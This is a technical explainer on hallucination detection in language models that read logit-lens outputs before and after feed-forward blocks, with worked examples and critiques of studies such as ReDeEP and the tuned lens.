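# Detecting hallucinations in language models by reading feed-forward layers with the logit lens

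## How a language model builds a prediction, and how the logit lens reads it

Large language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. A hallucination is fluent output that misstates a fact or asserts something that the documents in the prompt do not support. A hallucination detector is a program that scores a model's output for this risk, and some detectors use the numbers the model computes while producing each token. The logit lens makes these numbers easier to interpret by converting an intermediate state of the model into a provisional prediction of the next token. Since 2024, several detectors have applied it around the model's feed-forward blocks, which are widely thought to store much of what a model learned in training.

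### Kinds of error and kinds of detector

Surveys classify hallucinations in different ways. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual errors, failures to follow the user's instructions, and logical contradictions within an answer. They also count a true statement as a hallucination if the model reached it by faulty reasoning. A detector trained on right-or-wrong labels cannot learn to recognize such cases.

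For detectors built on the logit lens, the important distinction is between a false answer and one that departs from the supplied context. Li and colleagues' example of a factual error is the answer that Joe Biden became US President in 2020. He won the election that year but took office in January 2021. Departures from context occur mainly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to base its answer on. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer a RAG hallucination when it contradicts the retrieved text or makes claims that the text does not support.

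An answer can be unfaithful to the context without being factually wrong, and vice versa. Suppose a museum's web page, placed in the prompt, gives the closing time as five o'clock. If the page is out of date, a model that answers "six" may be right but unfaithful to the context, while a model that repeats "five" is faithful but wrong. Sun and colleagues study only cases in which the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. An answer that contradicts such text is also factually wrong, but an answer that only adds to it may well be true. A detector that works on labels for one kind of failure may therefore fail on labels for the other.

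Detectors also differ in the inputs they need. Some compare the finished answer with the retrieved documents and need only text. Others sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups the samples by meaning and treats a wide spread as a warning. Sampling works on models available only through a commercial interface, but it requires generating every answer several times. A white-box detector needs the model's internal activations, which in practice means a model whose weights are available, but it can score an answer in a single pass, without extra samples or an external reference. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this advantage.

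The distinction between black-box and white-box methods is not sharp, because some detectors use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens. One such measure is length-normalised entropy, which Yang and colleagues group with the black-box methods in their literature review and with the white-box baselines in their experiments.

### One layer of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the text with a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The model then converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that might come next.

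*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each component computes a result from the stream's current value and adds it to the stream rather than replacing what is there, so the stream serves as a shared channel that carries information from earlier components to later ones.

Consider one token position, and write xₗ₋₁ for the residual stream as it enters layer l. The attention block acts first. It consists of several heads, each of which computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions. The heads' outputs together make up the attention write, aₗ:

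uₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ, where aₗ = Attentionₗ(Normₗ(xₗ₋₁))

The notation leaves out the earlier positions, which attention also draws from. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the model takes from a retrieved document must reach the answer through attention.

The vector uₗ is the state before the feed-forward block, or FFN. The FFN works on this position alone. In its standard form it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it into many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the original size. That result is the FFN write, mₗ:

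xₗ = uₗ + mₗ, where mₗ = FFNₗ(Normₗ(uₗ))

The vector xₗ is the state after the FFN, and it enters layer l + 1, which repeats the same steps. "Norm" is a normalisation step that rescales a vector to a standard size before the block processes it. Many accounts omit it from the equations for simplicity.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, unroll these equations down to the first layer:

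xₗ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

Here x₀ is the token's initial vector. Each write remains a separate term, so researchers can hope to measure how much a single FFN contributes to a prediction. A term can also cancel an earlier one instead of adding new content. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some FFN neurons write the negative of what they read, which would remove that information from the stream.

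Newer models use different FFN designs. Llama 3 has a gated FFN, in which one set of computed values scales another, and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative FFNs. The block still adds one vector to the stream, so the equations hold. This additive structure carries over to large models because it is part of the architecture, but it is not enough to determine what a given FFN's output means. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy models with at most two layers and no FFNs, and they reported much less success in understanding FFNs.

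### The logit lens

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving positive probabilities that sum to one.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, proposed performing the same conversion early. For any vector z of the right size,

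lens(z) = softmax(W · Norm_final(z))

where Norm_final is the model's own final normalisation. The method requires no training, and at the last layer it returns exactly the model's real output. The original post differed in a detail: it read GPT-2's states after normalisation but before the learned scaling that normally follows, whereas Yang and colleagues apply the complete final normalisation.

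In GPT-2, the lens's readings made sense surprisingly early. The first layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the distribution was often close to the final one, and the remaining layers refined it. Intermediate guesses could be wrong in understandable ways. For example, the abstract of the GPT-3 paper continues "model with 175" with "billion". The lens showed "million" at an earlier layer, and the model's final prediction was a comma.

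A low lens probability does not prove that the model lacks the information. In another of the post's examples, the text repeats a phrase, and the last word of the repetition should be a copy of the earlier word "plasma". GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" became the lens's top reading only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have carried some representation of the word in a form that the lens did not decode as a prediction of it.

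The logit lens is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compensate in the next layer's weights. Its outputs would stay the same, but the intermediate readings would be gibberish. The post gives two possible reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy to pass a vector on almost unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. The author presented this as a plausible explanation, but was puzzled that it did not account for why traces of the input token faded so abruptly after the first layer.

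As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a model's final output depends on the current state plus the sum of all later writes, and the logit lens sets those writes to zero. It therefore shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that point, which the model never does. Belrose and colleagues found the readings unreliable in several model families.

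A detector can apply the lens at three places relevant to a layer's FFN, including uₗ, the state just before it, and xₗ, the state just after. Reading uₗ gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there, and reading xₗ gives the prediction after the FFN. Only mₗ separates the two states, so comparing the readings isolates what the FFN changed. Sun and colleagues base their parametric knowledge score on this comparison.

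The remaining option is to read mₗ by itself, without the stream. Yang and colleagues read the FFN write and the attention write this way, alongside the state after the FFN, and test the state before the FFN as an alternative. They justify this by noting that the writes occupy the same vector space as the stream, but caution that the result expresses the "readout preferences of an isolated write" and is not itself a next-token prediction. Another reason for caution is that the final normalisation in the formula brings every vector to roughly the same size, so a weak write and a strong one that point in the same direction produce almost the same reading.

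### Measuring what an FFN changed

A lens reading contains one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and detectors compress it into a single number. Shannon entropy measures how widely one distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

The sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is about 10.8 nats.

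Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ), which changes if p and q trade places. JSD removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, r = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r)

It is zero for identical distributions and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693 nats.

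Take a vocabulary of three tokens. Before the FFN the lens gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and after it (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The average of the two is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the divergence of the earlier reading from it is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.173 − 0.122 + 0 = 0.051

The later reading has the same three values in a different order and gives the same result, so the JSD is about 0.051 nats, which is modest. The entropy stays at about 0.898 nats because it doesn't depend on which tokens have which probabilities. But the FFN has changed the model's top answer, and the second token's probability has risen by 0.3, a large gain.

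Reading the FFN write alone gives yet another distribution. If we ignore normalisation, the logits simply add, so the write must have halved the first token's odds relative to the third and doubled the second's. The write alone therefore gives the three tokens odds of 0.5 to 2 to 1, or probabilities of roughly 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29 after softmax.

| Where the lens is applied | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy (nats) |
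|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the FFN | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
| State after the FFN | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
| FFN write alone, normalisation left out | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.956 |

The third token gets 0.29 in the reading of the write, even though its probability did not change, because the write pushed the first token down.

None of these numbers shows which token is correct. If the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the tokens are "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", in that order, the FFN has corrected a mistake. If the first two names were swapped, the FFN would have introduced a mistake, but every figure in the table would be the same. A detector that treats high JSD or high entropy as a warning relies on hallucinated text tending to have high values, which only experiments on labelled examples can establish.

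### From readings to a verdict

Researchers commonly collect readings by teacher forcing, which means running the model over existing text and recording its states without letting it generate anything. One pass covers every position in the text. Taking one reading per layer gives 28 numbers per position in Qwen2.5-7B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B, two of the models that Yang and colleagues test. If a person or another model wrote the text, the states show how the model under study processes those words, which is not necessarily how it would behave while producing an error of its own.

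Many detectors then use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as "hallucinated" from the internal measurements. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the measurements, while a probe with hidden layers can also use interactions between them. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may rely on a feature that happens to accompany the label. As a safeguard, they describe training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A correlation may be enough for flagging doubtful answers if it persists in the texts on which people use the detector, but it does not support the claim that a particular FFN caused the hallucination.

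Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Researchers often report differences in points, where one point is 0.01.

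AUROC depends only on ranking, so users can't tell from it alone where to set the threshold or how many flags will be false. Yang and colleagues balance their datasets so that about half the answers are hallucinated. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers at some threshold, then 80% of its flags are right on balanced data. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, about 17% of its flags would be right at the same threshold, even though its AUROC would be the same.

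## Whether the logit lens reads feed-forward blocks correctly

Detectors that apply the logit lens before and after a feed-forward block make three assumptions about the model. The first is that its intermediate states use the same coordinates as its final states; otherwise the unembedding matrix will decode them wrongly. The second is that feed-forward blocks supply stored knowledge while attention supplies the context. The third is that the difference between the two readings reflects what the block contributed to the output. Each assumption is partly true. A detector can still work where one fails, but there is then less reason to expect it to work on another model.

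### Intermediate states and the output layer's coordinates

The unembedding matrix normally receives states only from the last layer. To test how well it decodes earlier ones, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the logit lens gives each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, and compared it with the token's average probability in the model's output. If the readings from an early layer were only less informed versions of the final prediction, they might not predict "penguin" in the right sentences, but they would still predict it about as often overall. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, which means the lens favoured certain tokens whatever the text was about. For comparison, the final outputs of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, one with 160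 million parameters and one with 12 billion, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The logit lens failed more visibly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT. In more than half the layers of these models, the lens's top token was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token. Comparing the lens's readings before and after a feed-forward block in such a layer might mainly measure how far the block moved the state away from the input token.

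Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. The writes of later layers may not average out to zero, in which case a lens that leaves them out decodes a vector unlike those the unembedding matrix normally receives. The directions in which states vary also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned translator at each layer:

tuned lensₗ(z) = softmax(W · Norm_final(Aₗz + bₗ))

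The vector bₗ represents the average of the missing writes, and the matrix Aₗ converts layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training starts with Aₗ as the identity matrix and bₗ as zero, which gives the plain logit lens. It then adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's reading. The model's weights stay frozen, and training needs no labels.

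The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and the choice of lens affected measures computed from the readings, such as prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same question. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with the tuned lens, but with the logit lens it was weaker on eight of them and negative on two. On a test of whether two questions are paraphrases, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. A detector that used the logit lens and treated a top token that settled in late layers as a sign of difficulty would have had the relationship backwards on that test, although a probe trained on labels could have learned either direction.

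Detectors now mostly target newer families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the evidence on whether the logit lens reads these models correctly is mixed. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To make training feasible, they restricted each translator to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, which has far fewer free parameters than a full translator. Training for the 70-billion-parameter model still took a total of about 360 machine-hours on four-GPU machines, so the logit lens still has the practical advantage of needing no training.

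Pettyjohn and colleagues then used the readings to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the input to hijack the model. On two sets of science questions, the trained lenses reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.67 in the larger model, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. The logit lens therefore misses usable information in a recent model. However, an injected command is a much cruder disturbance than a mistaken fact.

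*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the logit lens with a tuned lens on other model families. For geography tasks in a Gemma model, its score for what the lens recovers at layer 22 rose from 0.260 with the logit lens to 0.698 with the tuned lens. In a Qwen model, the score at the final layer rose from 0.002 to 0.576. The 0.002 is unexpected, because a logit lens applied after the last layer should reproduce the model's real output exactly. It may come from how or where the lens was applied rather than from a mismatch of coordinates.

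The same paper also reports a result that favours the logit lens. Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to change a model's output, and its effect depends on the layer where they add it. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best or nearly the best place to steer for four of five kinds of task. Choosing the layer with the tuned lens worked well for only one. For analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three layers away from the best one, and steering there achieved 8% of the best available effect. Steering acts on the raw state of the residual stream, which the logit lens decodes without translating it first.

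Other checks found that the choice of lens made little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found no significant effect, but it used only 100 prompts and one random seed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that in five Pythia models, the readings converge on the final prediction later for rare tokens than for common ones, and that the delay was similar under both lenses. Its tuned lenses were trained on random token sequences, which makes the check less demanding than one on natural text.

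The delay for rare tokens matters for detecting factual errors because names, dates and places are often rare. When a late FFN changes the prediction a lot, the cause may be an uncommon word rather than a false one. Wrong answers settle only slightly later than right ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) applied the tuned lens to five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families and correlated prediction depth with whether the answer was wrong. Nearly all the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.3, so the tuned lens's better coordinates did not by themselves make prediction depth a strong sign of error. Prediction depth considers only the top token, so entropy or JSD could carry more information.

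The tuned lens is also a biased reference, because it is trained to match the final output and can show an answer that the model has yet to compute at that layer. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. They also describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which translates a state according to the average effect that small changes to it have on the final layer. It works best in the middle of the network, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

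Trained translators create a further problem when the states before and after an FFN are compared. If each state has its own translator, part of the difference between the readings may come from the translators. Using one translator for both would avoid this, and it seems feasible because Belrose and colleagues found that translators usually work on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The shared translator would still fit one state better than the other. The logit lens avoids the problem because it decodes both states in the same way. Some of its bias may also be common to both readings, but this bias will not simply cancel because the softmax and the normalisation are non-linear.

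### Stored facts and supplied context

The idea that FFNs hold factual knowledge starts from their structure. The FFN's first matrix has one row kᵢ for each hidden unit, or neuron, and its second matrix has one column vᵢ for each. Leaving out constant terms, the FFN write is therefore a weighted sum:

mₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = f(kᵢ · Normₗ(uₗ))

Here f is the block's nonlinear function. The key kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i activates for a given state, and the neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by αᵢ, to the stream. In a gated FFN, a second product with the state scales each αᵢ, but the write is still a weighted sum of value vectors. The largest GPT-2 has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and a single write can combine the value vectors of many of them.

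In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that this arrangement works as a key-value memory. They found that keys in lower layers tended to match surface patterns, such as texts ending in the same word, while keys in upper layers more often matched a topic. In the upper layers, decoding a value vector through the output matrix also gave some indication of the word that followed texts matching its key. In a 2022 follow-up, the same group treated each term αᵢvᵢ as a separate update to the prediction. They found that many value vectors promoted sets of related tokens, and that FFNs worked mainly by promoting candidates and less by eliminating them.

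This is why an FFN's effect can be read as retrieved knowledge. If the state represents a question about Australia's capital, some keys match it, and their value vectors raise the logit of "Canberra". *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) also cites experiments that altered the internal states of language models and found the FFNs in middle layers crucial for recalling facts. Such interventions are stronger evidence than decoded vectors because they show that a model needs these blocks to produce certain facts. They do not show that everything the blocks write is a fact.

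The more specific claim that individual facts reside in small sets of "knowledge neurons" is harder to defend. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues applied the usual methods for locating facts to grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows, and the methods located grammatical patterns much as they located facts. Niu and colleagues concluded that FFN weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge in the ordinary sense. Geva and colleagues' own results are also evidence against treating an FFN's output as one retrieved entry, because the top token of the whole output usually differed from the top token of every value vector in it.

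The roles of FFNs and attention also overlap. An FFN's coefficients αᵢ depend on uₗ, which includes information that attention brought in from the prompt. When a retrieved document mentions a city, the FFN can promote related words, so its write depends on both the document and the weights. Attention also has trained weights, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues learned which words tend to occur together in the training text even without FFNs. The size of an FFN write therefore doesn't show whether the model used its context.

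Some neurons change how confident the prediction is without adding any fact. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons", whose value vectors are unusually large but lie mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. These neurons influence the output through the final normalisation. For example, suppose a state has length 3 and an FFN adds a vector of length 4 at a right angle to it, in a direction the unembedding matrix ignores. The new length is 5. If normalisation divides by length, every logit shrinks to three fifths of its previous value, and probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for three tokens become about (0.50, 0.33, 0.17).

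The write favours no token and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, but entropy rises from 0.898 to about 1.014 nats, and the JSD between the readings is about 0.007. TriLens would read this write by itself, which would give every token the same logit and therefore the highest possible entropy.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which move the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of words in text. Both kinds of neuron could help a detector, since a model's predictions may well be less certain when they are wrong. But the detector's score would then reflect a confidence adjustment, so it would be misleading to call it a measure of parametric knowledge.

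### From a changed reading to a contribution

Normalisation complicates every comparison around an FFN, not just those involving entropy neurons. Write s(z) for the factor by which the final normalisation divides a vector z, and w for a token's row of the unembedding matrix, with any learned scaling included. With the simpler kind of normalisation that Llama and Qwen use, the token's logit changes across the FFN by

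w · mₗ / s(xₗ) + w · uₗ × (1/s(xₗ) − 1/s(uₗ))

The change in logits that the lens measures across a feed-forward network (FFN) has two terms. The first is the FFN's direct effect on the token's logit. The second comes from rescaling everything already in the residual stream, including information that attention took from a document. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) combines the two. The equations in Belrose et al. show a related difficulty, which is that the model normalises the sum of all layers' outputs together at the end of the network. The divisor therefore depends on later layers, so the direct effect that the lens measures at layer l generally differs in size from the effect on the real output.

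The softmax also distorts the JSD score by making it depend partly on how certain the prediction was before the FFN acted. Raising a token's logit by 2 relative to all others takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.99 to only 0.999. The same FFN output can therefore produce a large JSD when probability is spread across several tokens and almost none when one token already has most of it.

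Later layers can also cancel what an FFN writes. If an FFN raises the logit of "Sydney" by 2 and an attention block five layers later lowers it by 2, their combined effect on the output is close to zero. A detector that adds up the changes across layers would still count the FFN's change, and if it also measured attention, it would count both.

Even where none of this happens, a lens reading is only correlational, like the output of a probe. To find out whether the model uses what the lens decodes, researchers have to change the state and observe the output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's reading, then erased the same directions while the model ran. Directions with more influence on the lens also had more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so the tuned lens relies on features that affect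 the model's output. In a related test on Pythia 160M, interventions changed the tuned lens's reading and the model's output in somewhat more similar ways than they changed the logit lens's reading and the output. Both experiments concern whole states, so they do not establish that the change across a single FFN has the effect its reading suggests.

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared separate components using toxic language. At six kinds of location in each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they measured how often trained lenses predicted toxic tokens. They then subtracted a "toxicity direction" at selected locations to see how the model's output changed. The lenses predicted toxic tokens least often at FFN outputs, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxicity the most. Subtracting it from FFN inputs, where the lenses often predicted toxic tokens, made the output more toxic.

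Across the six kinds of location, the rank correlation between visible toxicity and the effect of the intervention was −0.43. With only six ranks, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that the lens generally points to the wrong places. The FFN results do show, however, that a weak reading does not always mean a weak influence. Lens readings were more useful for choosing where to intervene in another of their experiments, on questions that required combining two facts. Adding a missing fact at the layer the lens selected achieved 61% of the best possible gain, compared with 34% at the final layer.

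### Late suppression in character counting

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, shows why reading states around each block is appealing and why the result is difficult to interpret. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

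Linear probes nevertheless recovered the correct counts from the models' state at the last token of the word, with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. Datta and colleagues kept the test words out of the probes' training data but did not run a control with random labels, arguing that the split already prevented memorisation.

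They then applied the logit lens before each attention block, before each FFN, and after the last layer. Consecutive readings therefore enclose one block at a time. At each point they calculated the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one, and interpreted a widening gap as suppression of the correct answer. Averaged over about 100 wrongly answered prompts, most of the widening occurred at the end of the network:

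| Block | Widening of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B (percentage points) | Widening of the gap in LLaMA3.2-3B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FFN, second-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| FFN, last layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that these late blocks replace a correct count with a simple default. Larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and instruction-tuned versions had similar profiles. If this account is right, comparing logit lens readings before and after late FFNs could detect this error. The account also shows the limits of the division between memory and context, because in Qwen the last attention block did at least as much damage as the last FFN.

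But a widening gap does not prove that a block lowered the correct answer's probability. If the correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while the wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.45, the gap grows by 20 points even though the correct answer's probability has doubled. Some widening is also inevitable, because the study selected prompts on which the wrong answer ended up more probable, and early readings usually give every candidate a low probability. In Qwen, the correct answer even seems to have gained probability. The last layer raised the default answer's probability by about 30 points, while its two blocks widened the gap by only 17. If both figures describe the same prompts, the correct answer must have gained about 13 points.

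The study's only intervention was activation patching. Datta and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is". They copied internal values from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered one, and measured how far this restored the preference for the original count. They measured that preference with a difference between logits rather than probabilities, because a token's probability becomes a poor measure once the token drops out of the top predictions.

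Datta and colleagues found no attention head dedicated to carrying the count. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring one head that the study places in the final layer reduced the preference for the correct count by 10 to 15%, which supports the claim that some late components work against the correct count. The evidence that FFNs do so is weaker, because the main patching result for late suppression concerns this head. Datta and colleagues also consider patching less precise than the lens for isolating suppression. For patching, they kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt over the average of its rivals, whereas the lens analysis covered prompts that the model got wrong.

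They did not test any repair. A more direct experiment would be to remove the last FFN's output on the failed prompts and check whether the correct count appears. Sun and colleagues did intervene on the FFNs that ReDeEP identifies, but they studied answers that depart from a retrieved document, not counting errors.

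## ReDeEP: comparing predictions before and after each feed-forward block

ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2024, introduced the practice of scoring hallucinations by comparing logit-lens readings before and after a feed-forward block. They designed it to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tested it on chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The name is short for "Regressing Decoupled External context score and Parametric knowledge score".

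One of the paper's examples is a question about preparing for an ultrasound. According to the retrieved document, the recommended time for 3D scans is weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. Llama2-70B's answer was to book between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". Sun and colleagues attribute the mistake to interference from the model's internal knowledge, in which the best period was weeks 24 to 32. In another example, about the weight of lunar samples, the model's internal knowledge also conflicted with the document, but the answer followed the document. Such a conflict is therefore not enough to predict a hallucination, and ReDeEP is intended to measure how much the model drew on the document and on its internal knowledge while writing a particular answer.

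ReDeEP argues that earlier detectors fail to separate the model's memory from the context. A classifier trained on hidden states uses input that mixes the two, while a program that compares the answer with the document ignores the model's memory. ReDeEP computes one score from FFNs and another from attention heads, then combines them. The separation is incomplete because FFN outputs also depend on the context.

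### The two scores

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) of layer l at token t is the divergence between the logit-lens readings on either side of the FFN:

PKSₗ(t) = JSD(lens(uₗ), lens(xₗ))

Both states come from the position of token t, where the model predicts token t+1. This offset of one position matters little because the PKS of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. The averaging has a larger effect, since a single wrong date in a 150-word summary accounts for only a few of the tokens being averaged.

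The External Context Score (ECS) belongs to a single attention head. At token t, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens to which head h in layer l gives the most weight, for instance 30 tokens in a context of 300. It averages their last-layer states into one vector, e, and computes the cosine similarity between e and the last-layer state of token t:

ECSₗ,ₕ(t) = (e · x_L) / (‖e‖ ‖x_L‖)

Here L is the last layer. The score is high if the head attends to context tokens whose final representations resemble that of the token in the answer. The score does not use the vector that the head writes to the residual stream, so two heads can differ in ECS for a given token only if they attend to different parts of the context.

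Sun and colleagues call these measures intuitive proxies and accept that they may not be exact.

### Truthful and hallucinated answers compared

To see how the scores relate to hallucination, Sun and colleagues studied Llama2-7B-chat on the training set of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that human annotators checked for hallucinations. RAGTruth covers question answering, news summaries, and short texts written from structured data such as a restaurant's listing.

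Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average ECS in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. This is weaker evidence than 1,006 independent results would be, because every head's score uses the same last-layer state. An answer that stays close to the document's subject and wording will therefore tend to raise nearly all the scores together.

ReDeEP links the most informative attention heads to Copying Heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Elhage and colleagues proposed identifying such heads by the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how attending to each token changes the logits. These eigenvalues take a lot of computation in a large model, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and from bounds on where the eigenvalues can lie. Across heads, the resulting copying score had a correlation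 of 0.41 with the difference in ECS between truthful and hallucinated answers, and 0.46 with how well ECS tracked the labels. These correlations are moderate, and the score as described is flawed because it ranks heads by the absolute value of the trace, although a large negative trace indicates a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to.

A low ECS could mean that the heads attended to the wrong passage, or that the model attended to the right one and then failed to use it. ReDeEP distinguishes these cases by splitting each document into spans, finding the span that received the most attention while the model wrote a hallucination, and asking GPT-4o whether that span contained the relevant information. In 77.5% of cases, the span was enough to expose the conflict in the answer. In a second check, 65.2% of the spans contained information from another model's truthful answer. ReDeEP concludes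 that the model usually finds the right passage but loses the information later. It gives no corresponding percentages for truthful answers, so it is unclear whether attention was less accurate when the model hallucinated.

The FFNs' PKS was higher in hallucinated answers, most clearly in the later layers, where it also correlated with the hallucination label. Sun and colleagues named the late FFNs with strong correlations "Knowledge FFNs" and concluded that these FFNs add too much parametric knowledge. The evidence doesn't fully support this name, because they selected the FFNs by correlation with the label, not by testing whether the FFNs supply facts.

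A follow-up comparison has the same difficulty. The researchers took the questions the model had answered truthfully and asked them again without the documents. For the questions it could still answer, they compared its original answers with the hallucinated ones, and found that the original answers had higher ECS and lower PKS. They interpret this as FFNs adding less parametric knowledge, which is surprising for questions the model could answer from memory. Another possible explanation is that a model with both the document and its own knowledge is more confident and may settle on a token early, which keeps the JSD small. The comparison also leaves out truthful answers to questions the model could not answer without the document, so it cannot separate the effect of knowing the answer from that of staying faithful to the document.

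### Amplifying and removing FFNs

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the selected components affect the model's output. They multiplied what the five FFNs most strongly related to hallucination write by ten. As a control, they did the same to the nearest FFNs in adjacent layers, so that layer depth could not explain the result. They measured the change in the model's loss on truthful answers from RAGTruth; the loss rises as the model assigns those answers a lower probability. Amplifying these Knowledge FFNs raised the loss much more than amplifying their neighbours. Replacing the attention patterns of the top 32 Copying Heads with random noise also raised the loss more than doing so to other heads in the same layers.

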